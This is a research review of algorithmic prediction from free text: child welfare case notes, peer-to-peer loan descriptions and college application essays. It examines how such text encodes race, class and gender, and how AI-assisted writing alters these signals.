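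Both labels depend on institutions. Nwankwo and colleagues point out that placement depends partly on the housing supply and on decisions outside the nonprofit's control, and Lee and colleagues note that landlords may discriminate. A client who has done everything possible may still be on the streets two years later. An agency that used such predictions to decide whom to help first could give less help to people the housing system had already failed. In child protection, by contrast, high scores cause the harm.

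### Objections to predicting from case notes

Some researchers object to this use of notes even when group disparities are small. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, analysed notes on 462 families at a child welfare agency in the US Midwest. Saxena and other co-authors had suggested in an earlier survey of child welfare algorithms that text could add context to risk scores and reduce bias. The 2023 paper argues against this because notes record one side's view of a relationship in which parents have little power.

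In one case, a parent told a caseworker about a rodent infestation that the landlord was slow to fix. The caseworker called the landlord to press for action, but carried out a home safety assessment that put the new risk permanently on the family's record. The risk would remain in a model's input data even after an exterminator had dealt with the infestation. The parent's request for help would have added to the evidence against them, whereas a wealthier parent could have paid an exterminator without telling anyone.

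The researchers describe other problems with case notes. Workers who investigate new referrals know little about a family and may write down first impressions. Some workers record only appointments, while others describe a child's mood on every car journey. Inexperienced workers may leave out their own mistakes. Parents who decline a service they consider unnecessary can be recorded as cooperating poorly, which at least one risk assessment treats as a predictor. An earlier study of case notes, *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022), also warns that the notes rest on workers' impressions and could bias decisions.

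Standards for writing notes may limit some of these problems. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* that the notes they read were mostly neutral in tone, as caseworkers' training requires. But caseworkers who write in a neutral tone still choose which events to record.

The same study tested whether models could predict which of 277 families would be reunited with their children. The best model based on scores from standard risk questionnaires was 86% accurate but identified only 17% of the cases without reunification (1 of 6). A model based on 19 topics in the notes was 70% accurate and identified 36% of such cases (5 of 14). Models that combined scores and topics identified at most 9%. The researchers conclude that neither source is suitable for predicting these outcomes. The evidence is thin because the counts are so small. Reducing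 a family's entire file to 19 numbers also discards most of the detail that might have helped.

Many of the people affected oppose predictive models in child welfare more generally. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held workshops with 35 people, mostly parents who had been through the system and people who worked in it. Of the 32 who answered a survey question, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes and 5 agreed. Participants worried that the models would increase surveillance of poor, Black and Brown families, and that caseworkers would control the information that went into them. One worker argued that six earlier cases mean the agency failed to help six times, and are not evidence about the parents. The same argument applies to treating the presence of notes as a sign of risk.

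The sample was not representative because the researchers recruited through existing contacts and an organisation for affected parents. A few participants thought that models with the right data could reduce individual workers' biases while larger reforms were under way. Others wanted to use data to direct services to families or to evaluate the agencies themselves. Some feared that even a model for allocating help would bring more families under observation.

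One reply to these objections is to use notes to support caseworkers rather than to make predictions. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could track families' progress towards the goals in their service plans, working with a Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to avoid keeping families involved for longer than necessary. The models could point out possible gaps in the work, but failed where tracking a case required professional judgment, which is where workers would most want support. The paper also cites research in which caseworkers for homeless people were interested in summaries of notes.

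Such tools can also treat groups differently. Field and colleagues tested programs that find people's names in case notes, which could help a caseworker locate relatives to care for a child in an emergency. SpaCy, a widely used program, found 61% of Black clients' first names and 73% of White clients'. The best program found 96% and 98%, respectively. A caseworker who relied on spaCy could miss more of a Black child's relatives than a White child's.

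The same weakness affects redaction. For the risk model, the researchers first deleted the names of all clients listed in the county's records, then used spaCy to mask other names, so only the names of people missing from those lists could remain. An agency without such lists would leave more Black clients' names in the text, and the remaining names would be clues to race.

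## Loan descriptions and borrowers' circumstances

Borrowers who explain why they need a loan write about themselves, and they mention their faith, marriages and schooling. Lenders then learn whether a borrower repaid, but only for the people they chose to fund. Case notes may seem more open to prejudice than loan descriptions, because nurses and caseworkers write about other people, and labels such as removal from home or a housing placement depend on an institution's decision.

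### Predicting default from a borrower's own words

In *When Words Sweat*, Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019) studied Prosper, a US website where individuals lend money to strangers. Borrowers stated how much they wanted, from $1,000 to $25,000, and the highest interest rate they would accept. They could also write whatever they liked in a text box. Lenders then bid against each other on the interest rate. The researchers collected 122,479 loan requests from April 2007 to October 2008. Lenders funded 19,446 of these, and about a third of the funded loans defaulted.

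The text columns held TF-IDF values for 1,052 common words and two-word phrases, along with each description's length, reading level, spelling mistakes and share of long words. The structured features included the loan amount, interest rate, region, and the borrower's credit grade, debt-to-income ratio and home ownership. The researchers combined two logistic regressions and three tree-based models. The table gives the AUC on loans held back from training.

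| Borrowers | Text only | Financial and demographic data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.667 | 0.707 | 0.726 |
| High credit grades (AA, A) | 0.723 | 0.774 | 0.789 |
| Medium credit grades (B, C, D) | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.681 |
| Low credit grades (E, HR) | 0.618 | 0.626 | 0.656 |

Text raised the overall AUC by 0.019, which the researchers report as a 2.64% improvement. It helped most for borrowers with low credit grades, whose descriptions alone predicted default almost as well as their financial data did. The researchers also used the models with and without text to each pick the 1,000 loans with the highest expected profit, then calculated the result of investing $1,000 in each loan. The model with text would have earned $57,571 more on the $1 million invested.

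The comparison may understate how much information the descriptions contain. Lenders could read them and look at any photographs before bidding, and the bids set the interest rate. The model "without text" therefore reflected some of the lenders' reactions to the text.

Text adds less when the financial data are richer. Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, used Prosper requests from the same months but with fuller credit histories, including past delinquencies and recent credit inquiries. Adding text to a similar combination of models raised the AUC only from 0.741 to 0.745. Some of the value that Netzer and colleagues found in the text probably came from financial facts that a more complete table would have included in other columns.

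### Words about money, faith and family

The table sorts some of the words that most distinguished repaid from defaulted loans.

| Subject | More typical of repaid loans | More typical of defaulted loans |
|---|---|---|
| Money | reinvest, interest, after tax, minimum payment | payday loan, refinance |
| Education and work | graduate, promote | hard work, worker |
| Family | wedding | divorce, child support, son |
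| Religion | – | god, god bless |
| Appeals and explanations | – | please help, need help, explain why |

"Payday loan" describes a borrower's finances and is clearly relevant to repayment. It was among the most predictive phrases even in a model that included the credit grade. Divorce and child support also affect what a person can afford, but mentioning them reveals something about the person's marital status and family. "Graduate" may indicate better job prospects, but it also indicates education.

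"Reinvest" was 4.8 times as likely to appear in the description of a repaid loan as in that of a defaulted one. The word is a financial term, but it can also indicate the borrower's class. Cong and colleagues reprint an application from a banker and property developer who expected to earn well over $100,000 a year and wanted to borrow on Prosper to lend to other people there, a plan that few poor borrowers would have had.

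"God" was twice as likely to appear in the description of a defaulted loan as in that of a repaid one. Netzer and colleagues point to research in which reminders of God made people take more risks. Another possible explanation is that religious language is more common among people with less wealth to fall back on. The structured features included home ownership but not savings or relatives who could help, so a religious phrase could stand in for that missing information. It could also be a proxy for race. In the nursing notes that Adam and colleagues studied, "baptist" and "bible" were more typical of notes about Black patients.

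To illustrate their results, the researchers invented two requests for $2,000 to repair a roof. One borrower mentions hard work, a 25-year marriage and two sons, promises to repay and asks God to bless the lender. The other mentions a new home and a habit of paying bills on time. According to their analysis, the first borrower is about eight times as likely to default as the second, even with the same finances. The second borrower offers some evidence of reliability, but a long marriage is not an obvious reason for a lender to worry, so much of the difference must come from other things that tend to be true of borrowers who use such phrases.

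Netzer and colleagues also counted words in 64 standard categories, of which 14 were significantly related to repayment. Earlier research had linked several of these categories to lying or extroversion, so the researchers describe defaulters as writing like liars and extroverts, though they do not claim that defaulters meant to deceive. This interpretation is weak because one of the categories, social words, includes "mother" and "father", which a borrower who supports relatives has good reason to use.

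The evidence on family words is mixed. A topic that included "husband", "children", "medical" and "divorce" was linked to default, but a narrower category of family words had no significant link once the regression included the other categories. Hardship may therefore explain more of the topic's link to default than family life does.

Spelling and vocabulary could also reveal class. Netzer and colleagues cite research linking spelling mistakes to lower income and long words to more education. In their regressions, however, these features predicted repayment weakly or not at all. They may matter more to lenders. Cong and colleagues report 11.1 spelling and grammatical errors per 100 words in unfunded requests, 9.8 in loans that defaulted and 9.3 in loans that were repaid. A model trained to imitate lenders' decisions would probably penalise errors more than one trained on repayment.

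### Race, gender and age from photographs

About two-thirds of the funded requests included a picture. Human coders used the profile pictures to record each borrower's apparent gender, broad age group and race, with "cannot tell" as an option for gender and race. Netzer and colleagues added these codes to the structured features to measure what the text contributes beyond demographics.

The comparison measures whether text improves predictions when a model already has the coded attributes. It does not measure how well someone could infer those attributes from the text, so it does not show that the text is free of group information. A description might identify a borrower's gender perfectly and still improve predictions for other reasons.

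The demographic control is also incomplete. For borrowers without a usable picture, the text may be the model's only source of information about race or gender. If one group defaults more often, adding descriptions would improve predictions for these borrowers even if the text contained nothing useful except clues to group membership, and the improvement would look like information "beyond demographics". Appearance is also an imperfect guide to race, and the coders did not record education, religion or class.

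A lender could not keep the coded columns as controls. If it trains a new model without them, words associated with each group can carry the columns' effect instead, as in Landeiro and Culotta's unadjusted model of tweets.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), stating that the act does not authorise claims based only on a policy's unequal effects. The rule was due to take effect 90 days later. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law firm's publication, adopting a criterion as a proxy for a protected attribute still counts as intentional discrimination, and the rule does not change the Fair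 Housing Act or state laws. The National Fair Housing Alliance has challenged the rule in court (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

Some of the words in loan descriptions are barely proxies at all, since "divorce" can state a borrower's marital status outright.

Researchers could use the photograph codes for a more direct test by training a model to predict them from the descriptions, then comparing error rates by race and gender with and without text. The paper's main results break down accuracy by credit grade instead, and its regression tables omit the estimates for race, gender and age.

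### Only funded loans have outcomes

Netzer and colleagues' model recommended funding 21,631 of the 103,033 requests that lenders had turned down, but these recommendations cannot be checked because nobody knows whether the borrowers would have repaid. Unfunded borrowers were also quite different from funded ones. In Cong and colleagues' data, the riskiest credit grade accounted for 40% of unfunded requests but only 8% of funded loans.

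Selection can also distort what a model learns from words. In a hypothetical case, a religious phrase is unrelated to default among all applicants. Lenders also see a private signal, such as an applicant's answers to their questions. The signal is good for half of the applicants who use the phrase and half of those who don't. Applicants with a good signal default 20% of the time and the others 60%, so the overall rate is 40%.

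If lenders distrust the phrase, they may fund everyone who does not use it but require a good signal from those who do. Among funded loans, the default rate is then 20% with the phrase and 40% without it, so the phrase looks like a sign of reliability. If lenders are more lenient towards people who use the phrase, the rates are reversed and it looks like a warning. In both cases the model learns a spurious correlation, even though every repayment record is correct.

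Netzer and colleagues compared how strongly each word in Prosper loan requests was linked to default and to rejection, and found a moderate correlation of 0.354 between the two. "God" and "god bless" were linked more strongly to default than to rejection, so the researchers suggest that such words "tricked" lenders. But lenders' leniency towards religious borrowers could itself have created part of the link to default. Conversely, if lenders funded badly spelled requests only when something else about the borrower impressed them, spelling errors would look less risky among funded loans than they are among all applicants.

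Cong and colleagues try to correct for selection with a method that the economist James Heckman introduced in 1979. They model repayment and funding together:

repayment = f(x) + u₁, funding = g(x) + u₂

Here x is the information in the application, and u₁ and u₂ are everything else that affects each outcome. If lenders noticed good signs that the data do not record, u₁ and u₂ are positively correlated, and funded borrowers with unpromising applications tend to be safer than their applications suggest. The method estimates this correlation and adjusts the predictions for it.

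It does so by assuming that u₁ and u₂ follow a joint normal distribution. Both equations use the same information x, so the correction depends heavily on this assumption about unobserved factors. The correction would be more convincing if some variable affected funding but not repayment, such as a temporary shortage of lenders.

Repayment also depends on the terms of the loan. The average interest rate was 21.3% for borrowers who defaulted and 16.6% for those who repaid. Lenders presumably charged more when they thought default was more likely, but a higher rate also makes a loan harder to repay. If lenders demanded higher rates from one group because of prejudice, those rates could contribute to that group's defaults.

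### Risk scores from a language model

In *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo (2024) trained BERT to predict default from the loan description alone. They then added its risk score for each loan to a model that also used income, debt, credit score, employment length, home ownership, state and loan purpose. Their data covered 119,101 loans from Lending Club, another US platform, with descriptions written between 2008 and 2014. About 15% of the loans defaulted.

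The score raised the AUC from 0.658 to 0.664. By itself, it had an AUC of 0.571, well below the 0.667 for text on Prosper. Lending Club descriptions averaged 37 words, compared with 208 for funded loans on Prosper, which probably explains part of the difference. BERT also dates from 2018, and current language models might extract more information.

The risk score was weakly correlated with socioeconomic status (−0.07 with income and −0.13 with credit score), so poorer borrowers tended to receive slightly higher scores. Adding the score also reduced the importance of income and debt in the combined model. The weak correlations do not rule out stronger links with education or national origin. The table did not record either of these, or race or gender.

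The descriptions with the highest risk scores were often uninformative and contained mistakes such as "everthing" and "belive". Only one of the five borrowers with the highest scores defaulted, the same number as among the five with the lowest. Ten loans are too few to judge the score's accuracy well, but they show that it can penalise someone whose writing looks poor but who repays the loan.

In another case, a borrower with a score of 0.686 explained in imperfect English that they were three months behind on a loan at 25.8% interest. Their mother had died, and the family had paid to take her body to Nicaragua. The borrower defaulted. The combined model had predicted this mainly because of the score. The missed payments and funeral costs are good reasons to expect difficulty repaying, but the grammar and the mention of Nicaragua also suggest the borrower's national origin.

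Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo explain individual predictions by measuring how much each column contributed. This method treats the BERT score as one column, so it cannot separate the effect of the overdue debt from that of the grammar. A lender could test the effect of the grammar by correcting the English without changing the facts and recalculating the score. If the score fell substantially, the model would be penalising the writing itself.

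### Rewriting old applications with ChatGPT

Borrowers can now use chatbots to make such corrections themselves. This changes the text a lender receives without changing who is likely to repay. Cong and colleagues simulated the effect with 231,144 Prosper loan requests from 2007 and 2008, before anyone had such tools.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the loan descriptions. They told it to act as an experienced lending professional, make the text clearer, emphasise anything useful to lenders and make the borrower sound trustworthy, and they varied the wording of these instructions at random. In a test with 120 applications, people rated the rewritten versions 2.3 points higher for quality on a ten-point scale, and their willingness to lend rose by 1.5 points.

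Rewriting removed many of the surface features that can reveal education. Errors fell from 11.0 to 3.9 per 100 words, and the share of long words rose from 24% to 34%. The schooling a reader would need to understand the text rose from 10.6 to 15.7 years. Descriptions also became more alike. The standard deviations of the reading level and the error rate each fell by about half, and the average similarity between descriptions rose in every credit grade.

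The researchers then trained a model that combined BERT with the structured features to predict repayment. They compared three situations. In the table, the return is the annual return on the 1,000 loans with the highest expected profit, and a false positive is a loan that the model predicts will be repaid but that defaults.

| Situation | Training text | Test text | AUC | Return | False positive rate | False negative rate |
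|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Original | Original | 0.750 | 23.9% | 6.8% | 21.7% |
| Borrowers use AI, lenders do not adjust | Original | Rewritten | 0.742 | 14.5% | 15.1% | 18.9% |
| Borrowers use AI, lenders retrain | Rewritten | Rewritten | 0.750 | 20.6% | 12.2% | 19.9% |

Cong and colleagues define the false positive rate as false positives divided by "positive cases", apparently the loans that the model approves, instead of by all loans that default.

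When lenders did not adjust, the false positive rate rose by 8.3 percentage points and the false negative rate fell by 2.7. The model had probably learned to associate careful, detailed writing with repayment, so once everyone wrote that way, it predicted repayment for more borrowers, including more who would default. The return was then about the same as the 14.4% return of the best model without text.

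Retraining recovered much of the lost return. Cong and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance on structured features, whose share of the model's total feature importance rose from 84% to 88%. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the retrained model still had a higher return and AUC than the best models using only structured features. Either the rewritten text remained useful, or the newer type of model uses the same financial data better.

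Retraining did not help lenders who followed past practice. The researchers also trained models to imitate historical funding decisions instead of predicting repayment. These models returned 6.2% with the original text, 5.2% when only the borrowers changed their behaviour, and 2.1% after retraining. The paper says retraining more or less restored earlier efficiency for such lenders, but its own figures show that returns fell further. A model trained on past decisions cannot learn from them that polished writing no longer predicts repayment.

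### How far the simulation can be trusted

No lender or borrower took part in these transactions. The researchers used similar instructions for every application, but real borrowers would differ in how they used a chatbot and how much they changed their descriptions. The original borrowers also wrote during a financial crisis, and Prosper no longer uses free-text descriptions like theirs.

The returns also depend on inferred outcomes, because Cong and colleagues used a model of the same type to estimate whether borrowers whose requests were not funded would have repaid. If that model used the original descriptions, as seems likely, its estimates would tend to agree with those of a lender model given the same text. This would make the original descriptions look more valuable than they were and exaggerate the loss from rewriting them. AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.742, much less than returns did.

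### Borrowers with different credit grades

When lenders did not adjust, rewriting the loan descriptions improved the predicted chance of funding for most borrowers, by up to 6.5 percentage points in some credit groups. Borrowers with high credit scores gained the most. Their original descriptions were also more varied than those of borrowers with low scores, and rewriting reduced this difference.

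Part of the advantage may come from the difference in baseline funding rates. In the historical data, lenders funded 31% of requests in the best credit grade and 2% in the worst. If better writing raised the odds of funding by the same small proportion in both grades, the chance of funding would rise by far more percentage points in the best grade. But the researchers' regression linked errors to rejection most strongly for borrowers with low credit scores, so these borrowers may have had more to gain from polished writing relative to their low chance of funding.

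Cong and colleagues also varied the share of borrowers who used ChatGPT from 0% to 100% and trained the lender's model on each mixture. The benefit to a borrower grew until about half of all borrowers used it, then shrank as polished writing became normal. Almost everyone still gained something at every level, so the researchers expect everyone to adopt the tool if it is free.

Before that point, if borrowers with high credit scores adopt the tool first, as the researchers assume, a lender that retrains its model might learn to treat ordinary spelling mistakes as a stronger sign of risk. This would disadvantage borrowers who are slow to use a chatbot.

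The study did not examine race or gender, and results by credit grade are no substitute for that analysis. Rewriting the descriptions would probably hide some clues to education and national origin in a borrower's grammar, but it could leave in a mention of church, children or a funeral in Nicaragua.

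## College essays and family income

Researchers have tested how well college applicants' writing predicts their family income, but none of the lending studies did the same for borrowers' income. Selective US colleges usually ask for grades, test scores and personal essays, and use the essays to look for qualities that grades and scores don't measure.

### What essays reveal about income

*Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021) uses essays from a random sample of 59,723 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. Each applicant answered four of eight prompts in up to 350 words per answer, which produced 238,892 essays. The researchers combined each applicant's essays into one document of about 1,400 words.

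The researchers measured content and style separately. For content, a topic model grouped words that tend to occur together into 70 topics, then estimated how much of each document belonged to each topic. For style, the program LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) calculated 89 features, such as the frequency of commas, verbs and long words. Linear regressions then used these measures to predict household income and scores on the SAT, a standardised admission test. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a model explains among applicants it was not fitted to.

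| Predictors | Household income | SAT score |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.119 | – |
| Style | 0.129 | 0.436 |
| Topics | 0.161 | 0.486 |
| Topics and style | 0.17 | 0.53 |

The essays predicted income better than the SAT, which critics have called a "wealth test", but neither predicts an individual's income at all precisely. The essay model's R² of 0.161 means a correlation of 0.40 between predicted and actual income, compared with 0.34 for the SAT. If predicted and actual income followed a normal distribution, the essay model would place 63% of applicants on the correct side of the median income and the SAT would place 61%.

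The essays' advantage over the SAT in predicting income also depends on using four essays together. The working paper that preceded the article, *Essay Content is Strongly Related to Household Income and SAT Scores* (2021), includes results for single essays. Topics in the essay about a significant challenge had an R² of 0.105 for income, compared with 0.117 for the SAT among the same applicants. For the essay about creativity, the figures were 0.056 and 0.107.

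Applicants reported their household income themselves. The researchers suspected that many who reported less than $10,000 had given wrong figures, so they left all 1,911 of them out of the regressions. This probably removed some of the poorest applicants too. Random errors in the remaining figures would make the links with income look weaker than they are.

The researchers named the topics after their most typical words. These are some of the topics most strongly related to income and SAT scores:

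| Topic | Some typical words | Correlation with income | Correlation with SAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | province, Shanghai, WeChat | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Seeking answers | question, book, telescope | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Human nature | philosophy, notion, nuance | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Education opportunity | college, advantage, credit | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Time management | homework, stress, procrastinate | −0.23 | −0.40 |
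| Tutoring groups | tutor, college, AVID | −0.25 | −0.42 |

AVID is a college preparation programme aimed largely at students from groups underrepresented in higher education, so mentioning it is a clue to an applicant's school and family. The topic on China suggests national origin as well as income. Another topic combined "undocumented", "Latina" and "deport", words that can come close to stating an applicant's ethnicity.

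Applicants with higher SAT scores tended to write essays with more commas (correlation of 0.43), longer words (0.38) and fewer verbs (−0.47). The correlations with income followed a similar pattern. Standard readability formulas, which mostly combine sentence length with word length or difficulty, each explained less than 2% of the variation in income. A developer who checked only readability would therefore miss most of the signal.

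*AI and Holistic Review* (Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used 283,676 essays by 93,136 applicants to a selective public university system to predict gender and whether household income was above the median of roughly $43,000. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.79 for gender and 0.74 for income. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 58% of the time for gender and 50% for income. Logistic regression on word counts did almost as well as a neural network. All the applicants identified as Latinx, so differences between Latinx and other applicants cannot explain the income result.

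The score of 0.74 suggests a stronger signal than the 63% calculated above. The classifier could use every word instead of 70 topics, and a few very high incomes can lower R² without making it harder to tell whether a family is above or below the median.

These links matter when a university drops a column because it is related to class. The University of California decided in May 2021 to stop considering SAT scores. A model trained on its applications could still recover much of that information, because the essays explain about half of the variation in scores. Income accounts for only part of this relationship. Among applicants in the same tenth of the income distribution, essay topics still explained between a quarter and two-fifths of the variation in SAT scores. The essays therefore contain information about both academic skill and class, often in the same features.

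### Predicting admission without race and gender

Alvero and colleagues had no admission decisions, so they could not test how a model would use this information. In *Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing*, Lee, Thymes and colleagues (2023) trained models to reproduce a selective US university's decisions for 2022–23. They withheld race and gender, not income, so the evidence on class is indirect. But the study does test whether text makes up for attributes withheld from a model.

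The data covered 14,915 applicants. The structured features came from the application form and included test scores, honours and activities. Thirteen of these features recorded race or gender. The text consisted of a personal essay, two shorter essays specific to the university (the writing supplements) and teachers' recommendation letters. The researchers converted the text to TF-IDF values and topics, trained boosted decision trees on 80% of the applicants and ranked the other 2,983 by their predicted chance of admission. Each cell in the table gives the figure for models without race and gender, followed by the figure for models with them.

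| Text added | AUC | Underrepresented minorities in top tenth | Women in top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.809, 0.884 | 16%, 64% | 46%, 47% |
| All | 0.821, 0.892 | 21%, 64% | 48%, 46% |
| Personal essay | 0.804, 0.887 | 17%, 64% | 42%, 47% |
| Writing supplements | 0.829, 0.887 | 21%, 65% | 42%, 45% |
| Recommendation letters | 0.796, 0.884 | 15%, 62% | 58%, 47% |

Withholding race and gender lowered the AUC by 0.075 and cut the share of underrepresented minorities in the top tenth from 64% to 16%. Adding all the text recovered about a sixth of the lost AUC and a ninth of the lost share, but neither gain was statistically significant. The university had admitted only 29% of the people in the top tenth with the 64% share, so that share does not describe the university's choices. A ranking can exaggerate a difference in the labels, as in the worked example at the start of the report.

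Withholding the columns had barely changed the share of women, so there was little lost gender diversity to restore, although the researchers say that the recommendation letters restored it. Adding the letters raised the share of women from 46% to 58%, well above its level in any model given applicants' gender, and lowered the AUC. The model probably inferred gender from pronouns and relied on it in a way that did not improve its predictions.

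The essays may contain more information about race than the models recovered. The researchers did not try to predict race from the text, and their models had few positive examples to learn from. Acceptance rates of 22.8% for early applicants and 4.9% for the rest imply only about 800 admitted students in the training data, while the number of word columns was very large. Having so few examples for so many columns would also explain why adding some of the texts made predictions worse. A current language model might extract more from the same essays.

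### Context or a recovered attribute

The writing supplements did the most to restore accuracy. They raised the AUC from 0.809 to 0.829, which closed about a quarter of the gap with the model that included race and gender. One supplement let applicants write about their identity, and the researchers suggest that the answers revealed some of the withheld information.

An applicant who writes about identity may also describe working to support their family or attending a school with few advanced courses. Admissions officers consider such facts when they interpret grades. A model that does the same is using legitimate context, even if the facts are more common in one group.

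The supplements raised the AUC by 0.020 when the model lacked race and gender, but by only 0.003 when it had them. Most of the supplements' value therefore overlapped with those two columns, as it would if the model were inferring race from the essays. The overlap could also arise if race had been a proxy for hardships that the essays describe directly. The gain of 0.020 may also be partly luck, since its p-value was 0.045 and it was one of several comparisons.

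Testing within groups would provide better evidence, because a word that only marks the group cannot help rank two people in the same group. If the supplements improved the AUC among Black applicants alone and among White applicants alone, they would be supplying information besides race. A developer could also train one model to estimate race from the essays and give only that estimate to the admission model. If the estimate restored as much accuracy as the full text, the gain would not depend on the context in the essays.

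Another option is to use the rewriting test that Isley and colleagues applied to gender in master's applications, leaving the hardships and achievements unchanged. Their results show why the two explanations can both be true. Even when they had added no bias to the admissions scores, their model rated the male-presenting version of an application 0.64 points lower on average than the female-presenting one, with a margin of error of 0.56.

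They suggest that the embeddings missed some qualities that admissions officers valued and that were more common among women, so the model used gender as a substitute. A model with more features, including details of past academic performance, showed almost no difference between the two versions. Developers can test for this by adding a column for the context they think is missing. If the model then responds less to group cues, it was probably using the group as a substitute for that context.

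These tests can show what information a model relies on, but establishing whether the decisions it imitates were good requires a later outcome, such as college grades. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes models that predict college performance from a nationally representative sample of teenagers. A model without race ranked Black students incorrectly because test scores and other high school measures related to college success differently for Black and White students. Including race made it possible to admit more minority students with the same average grades. In such a case, inferring race from an essay could make the ranking more accurate, whether or not the law allowed it.

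Essays can also predict grades directly. In *The topography of thought*, students whose application essays covered a wider range of ideas got higher grades, even in subjects such as engineering that involve little essay writing. But grades exist only for students who enrolled, so such tests have the same selection problem as repayment records for funded loans.

In June 2023, after the 2022–23 decisions in the training data, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Part of the correlation between race and admission in those data therefore reflected a policy that has ended, and a model that inferred race from essays would reproduce the effects of that policy in later years. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, if it bears on their character or abilities.

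### Applicants who use AI

Essays have changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) studied 81,663 applications to the engineering school of a selective US university from the 2019–20 through 2023–24 admissions cycles. They used fee waivers, which require documented financial need, as a measure of low socioeconomic status.

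Nobody recorded which applicants had used AI, so the researchers estimated it from the wording. They treated each essay as a mixture of two sources:

P(text) = (1 − α) P_human(text) + α P_AI(text)

The researchers learned the human distribution from essays submitted before ChatGPT was widely available, and the AI distribution from essays that GPT-4o wrote for the same prompts. The estimate of α is the value between 0 and 1 that best fits the essay's words. An essay with a value of 0.1 resembles a mixture with 10% AI text, but AI did not necessarily write a tenth of it. They treat the estimates as evidence about trends, not as proof that a particular applicant used AI.

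In 2023–24, the average α was 0.102 for applicants with fee waivers and 0.080 for the others. Before ChatGPT, when almost no one could have used such a tool, the average was between about 0.03 and 0.05, so a large part of the later averages is probably error, although the rise since then is clear. About 40% of each group had an α of zero. The groups differed mainly in their share of heavy users, with α above 0.13 for 22.7% of applicants with fee waivers and 18.7% of the others. The researchers suggest that students who cannot afford tutors and essay coaches use AI instead.

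A higher α was associated with a lower chance of success, especially for poorer applicants. Success included a place on the waiting list. After adjustment for grades, test scores, sex, type of school and other characteristics, applicants with an α of 0.13 had lower odds of success than those with an α of zero, by 22% among applicants with a fee waiver and 11% among those without one. Over the same period, the gap in success rates between the two groups grew from 10.7 to 14.0 percentage points.

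It is unclear how much of this was due to AI. The Supreme Court's ruling came just before the 2023–24 cycle, and the gap between the groups had already departed from its trend in 2022, perhaps because of pandemic-era changes to testing requirements. The measure of AI use is also based on wording, so bland, general essays may resemble AI text and also fail to impress readers, whoever wrote them. One check would be whether essays from before ChatGPT with a high α were also less successful.

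There is better evidence that admissions officers react to AI use itself. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to a US master's program in public policy that prohibits AI assistance. GPTZero, a commercial detector, flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, but in 2025, 56% of applicants had at least one of their five essays flagged as primarily AI-written.

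Essay quality rose after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. Yet in the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission after adjustment for hundreds of other characteristics. Adjusting for essay quality as well increased the difference to 2.6 points. The program did not screen essays with a detector, but in an experiment its admissions officers distinguished AI-written from human essays with an AUC of 0.70. They gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after adjustment for quality and for GPTZero's result.

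This complicates the pattern in the simulation with rewritten loan descriptions, where a model that had not adjusted to AI approved more applicants. Human readers can adjust without retraining, so a model trained on past admission decisions may learn to favour polished writing up to 2022 and to distrust some kinds of it afterwards.

### Whether the old link still holds

The style of AI-written text is not socially neutral. *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 25,000 essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with essays written before ChatGPT by applicants to the University of California and a private engineering school. The AI essays used longer words and varied less in style than the applicants' essays.

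For many style features, no group of applicants wrote quite like the models. On about three-quarters or more of the features that differed most between groups of human writers, the AI essays were closer to those of applicants with a college-educated parent than to those of first-generation students. They were also closer to essays from neighbourhoods with high economic connectedness, a measure of how many friendships poorer residents have with richer people.

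The researchers then trained a regression to predict the economic connectedness of an applicant's neighbourhood from the style of the University of California essays (R² = 0.57). When they applied it to GPT-3.5's essays, the average prediction was 1.33, compared with an actual average of 0.84 among applicants. About a tenth of the applicants' neighbourhoods scored above 1.28. The predictions for GPT-4's essays were even higher. A model that had learned the link between style and class from applicants' essays would therefore wrongly predict that someone who submitted such an essay came from a very well-connected area.

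This experiment probably exaggerates the effect on real applications, because the models wrote whole essays without details about an applicant. Many people use AI only to edit, which leaves more of their own writing intact. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that rewriting by language models made texts more alike and weakened, but did not eliminate, the cues to their writers' personal traits. *Secret Keepers* (2024) found only a slight drop in how well texts predicted such traits.

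In the engineering school's 2020 applications, applicants with fee waivers used shorter words and simpler prose than the others. By 2024, the two groups had largely converged, and the change sped up after ChatGPT's release. Among applicants with an α above zero, the average word had 4.72 letters in essays by those with fee waivers and 4.71 in essays by the rest. Long words, which Alvero and colleagues had linked to higher incomes in 2016, no longer distinguished these groups. A measure of vocabulary variety was still 5% lower for applicants with fee waivers, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

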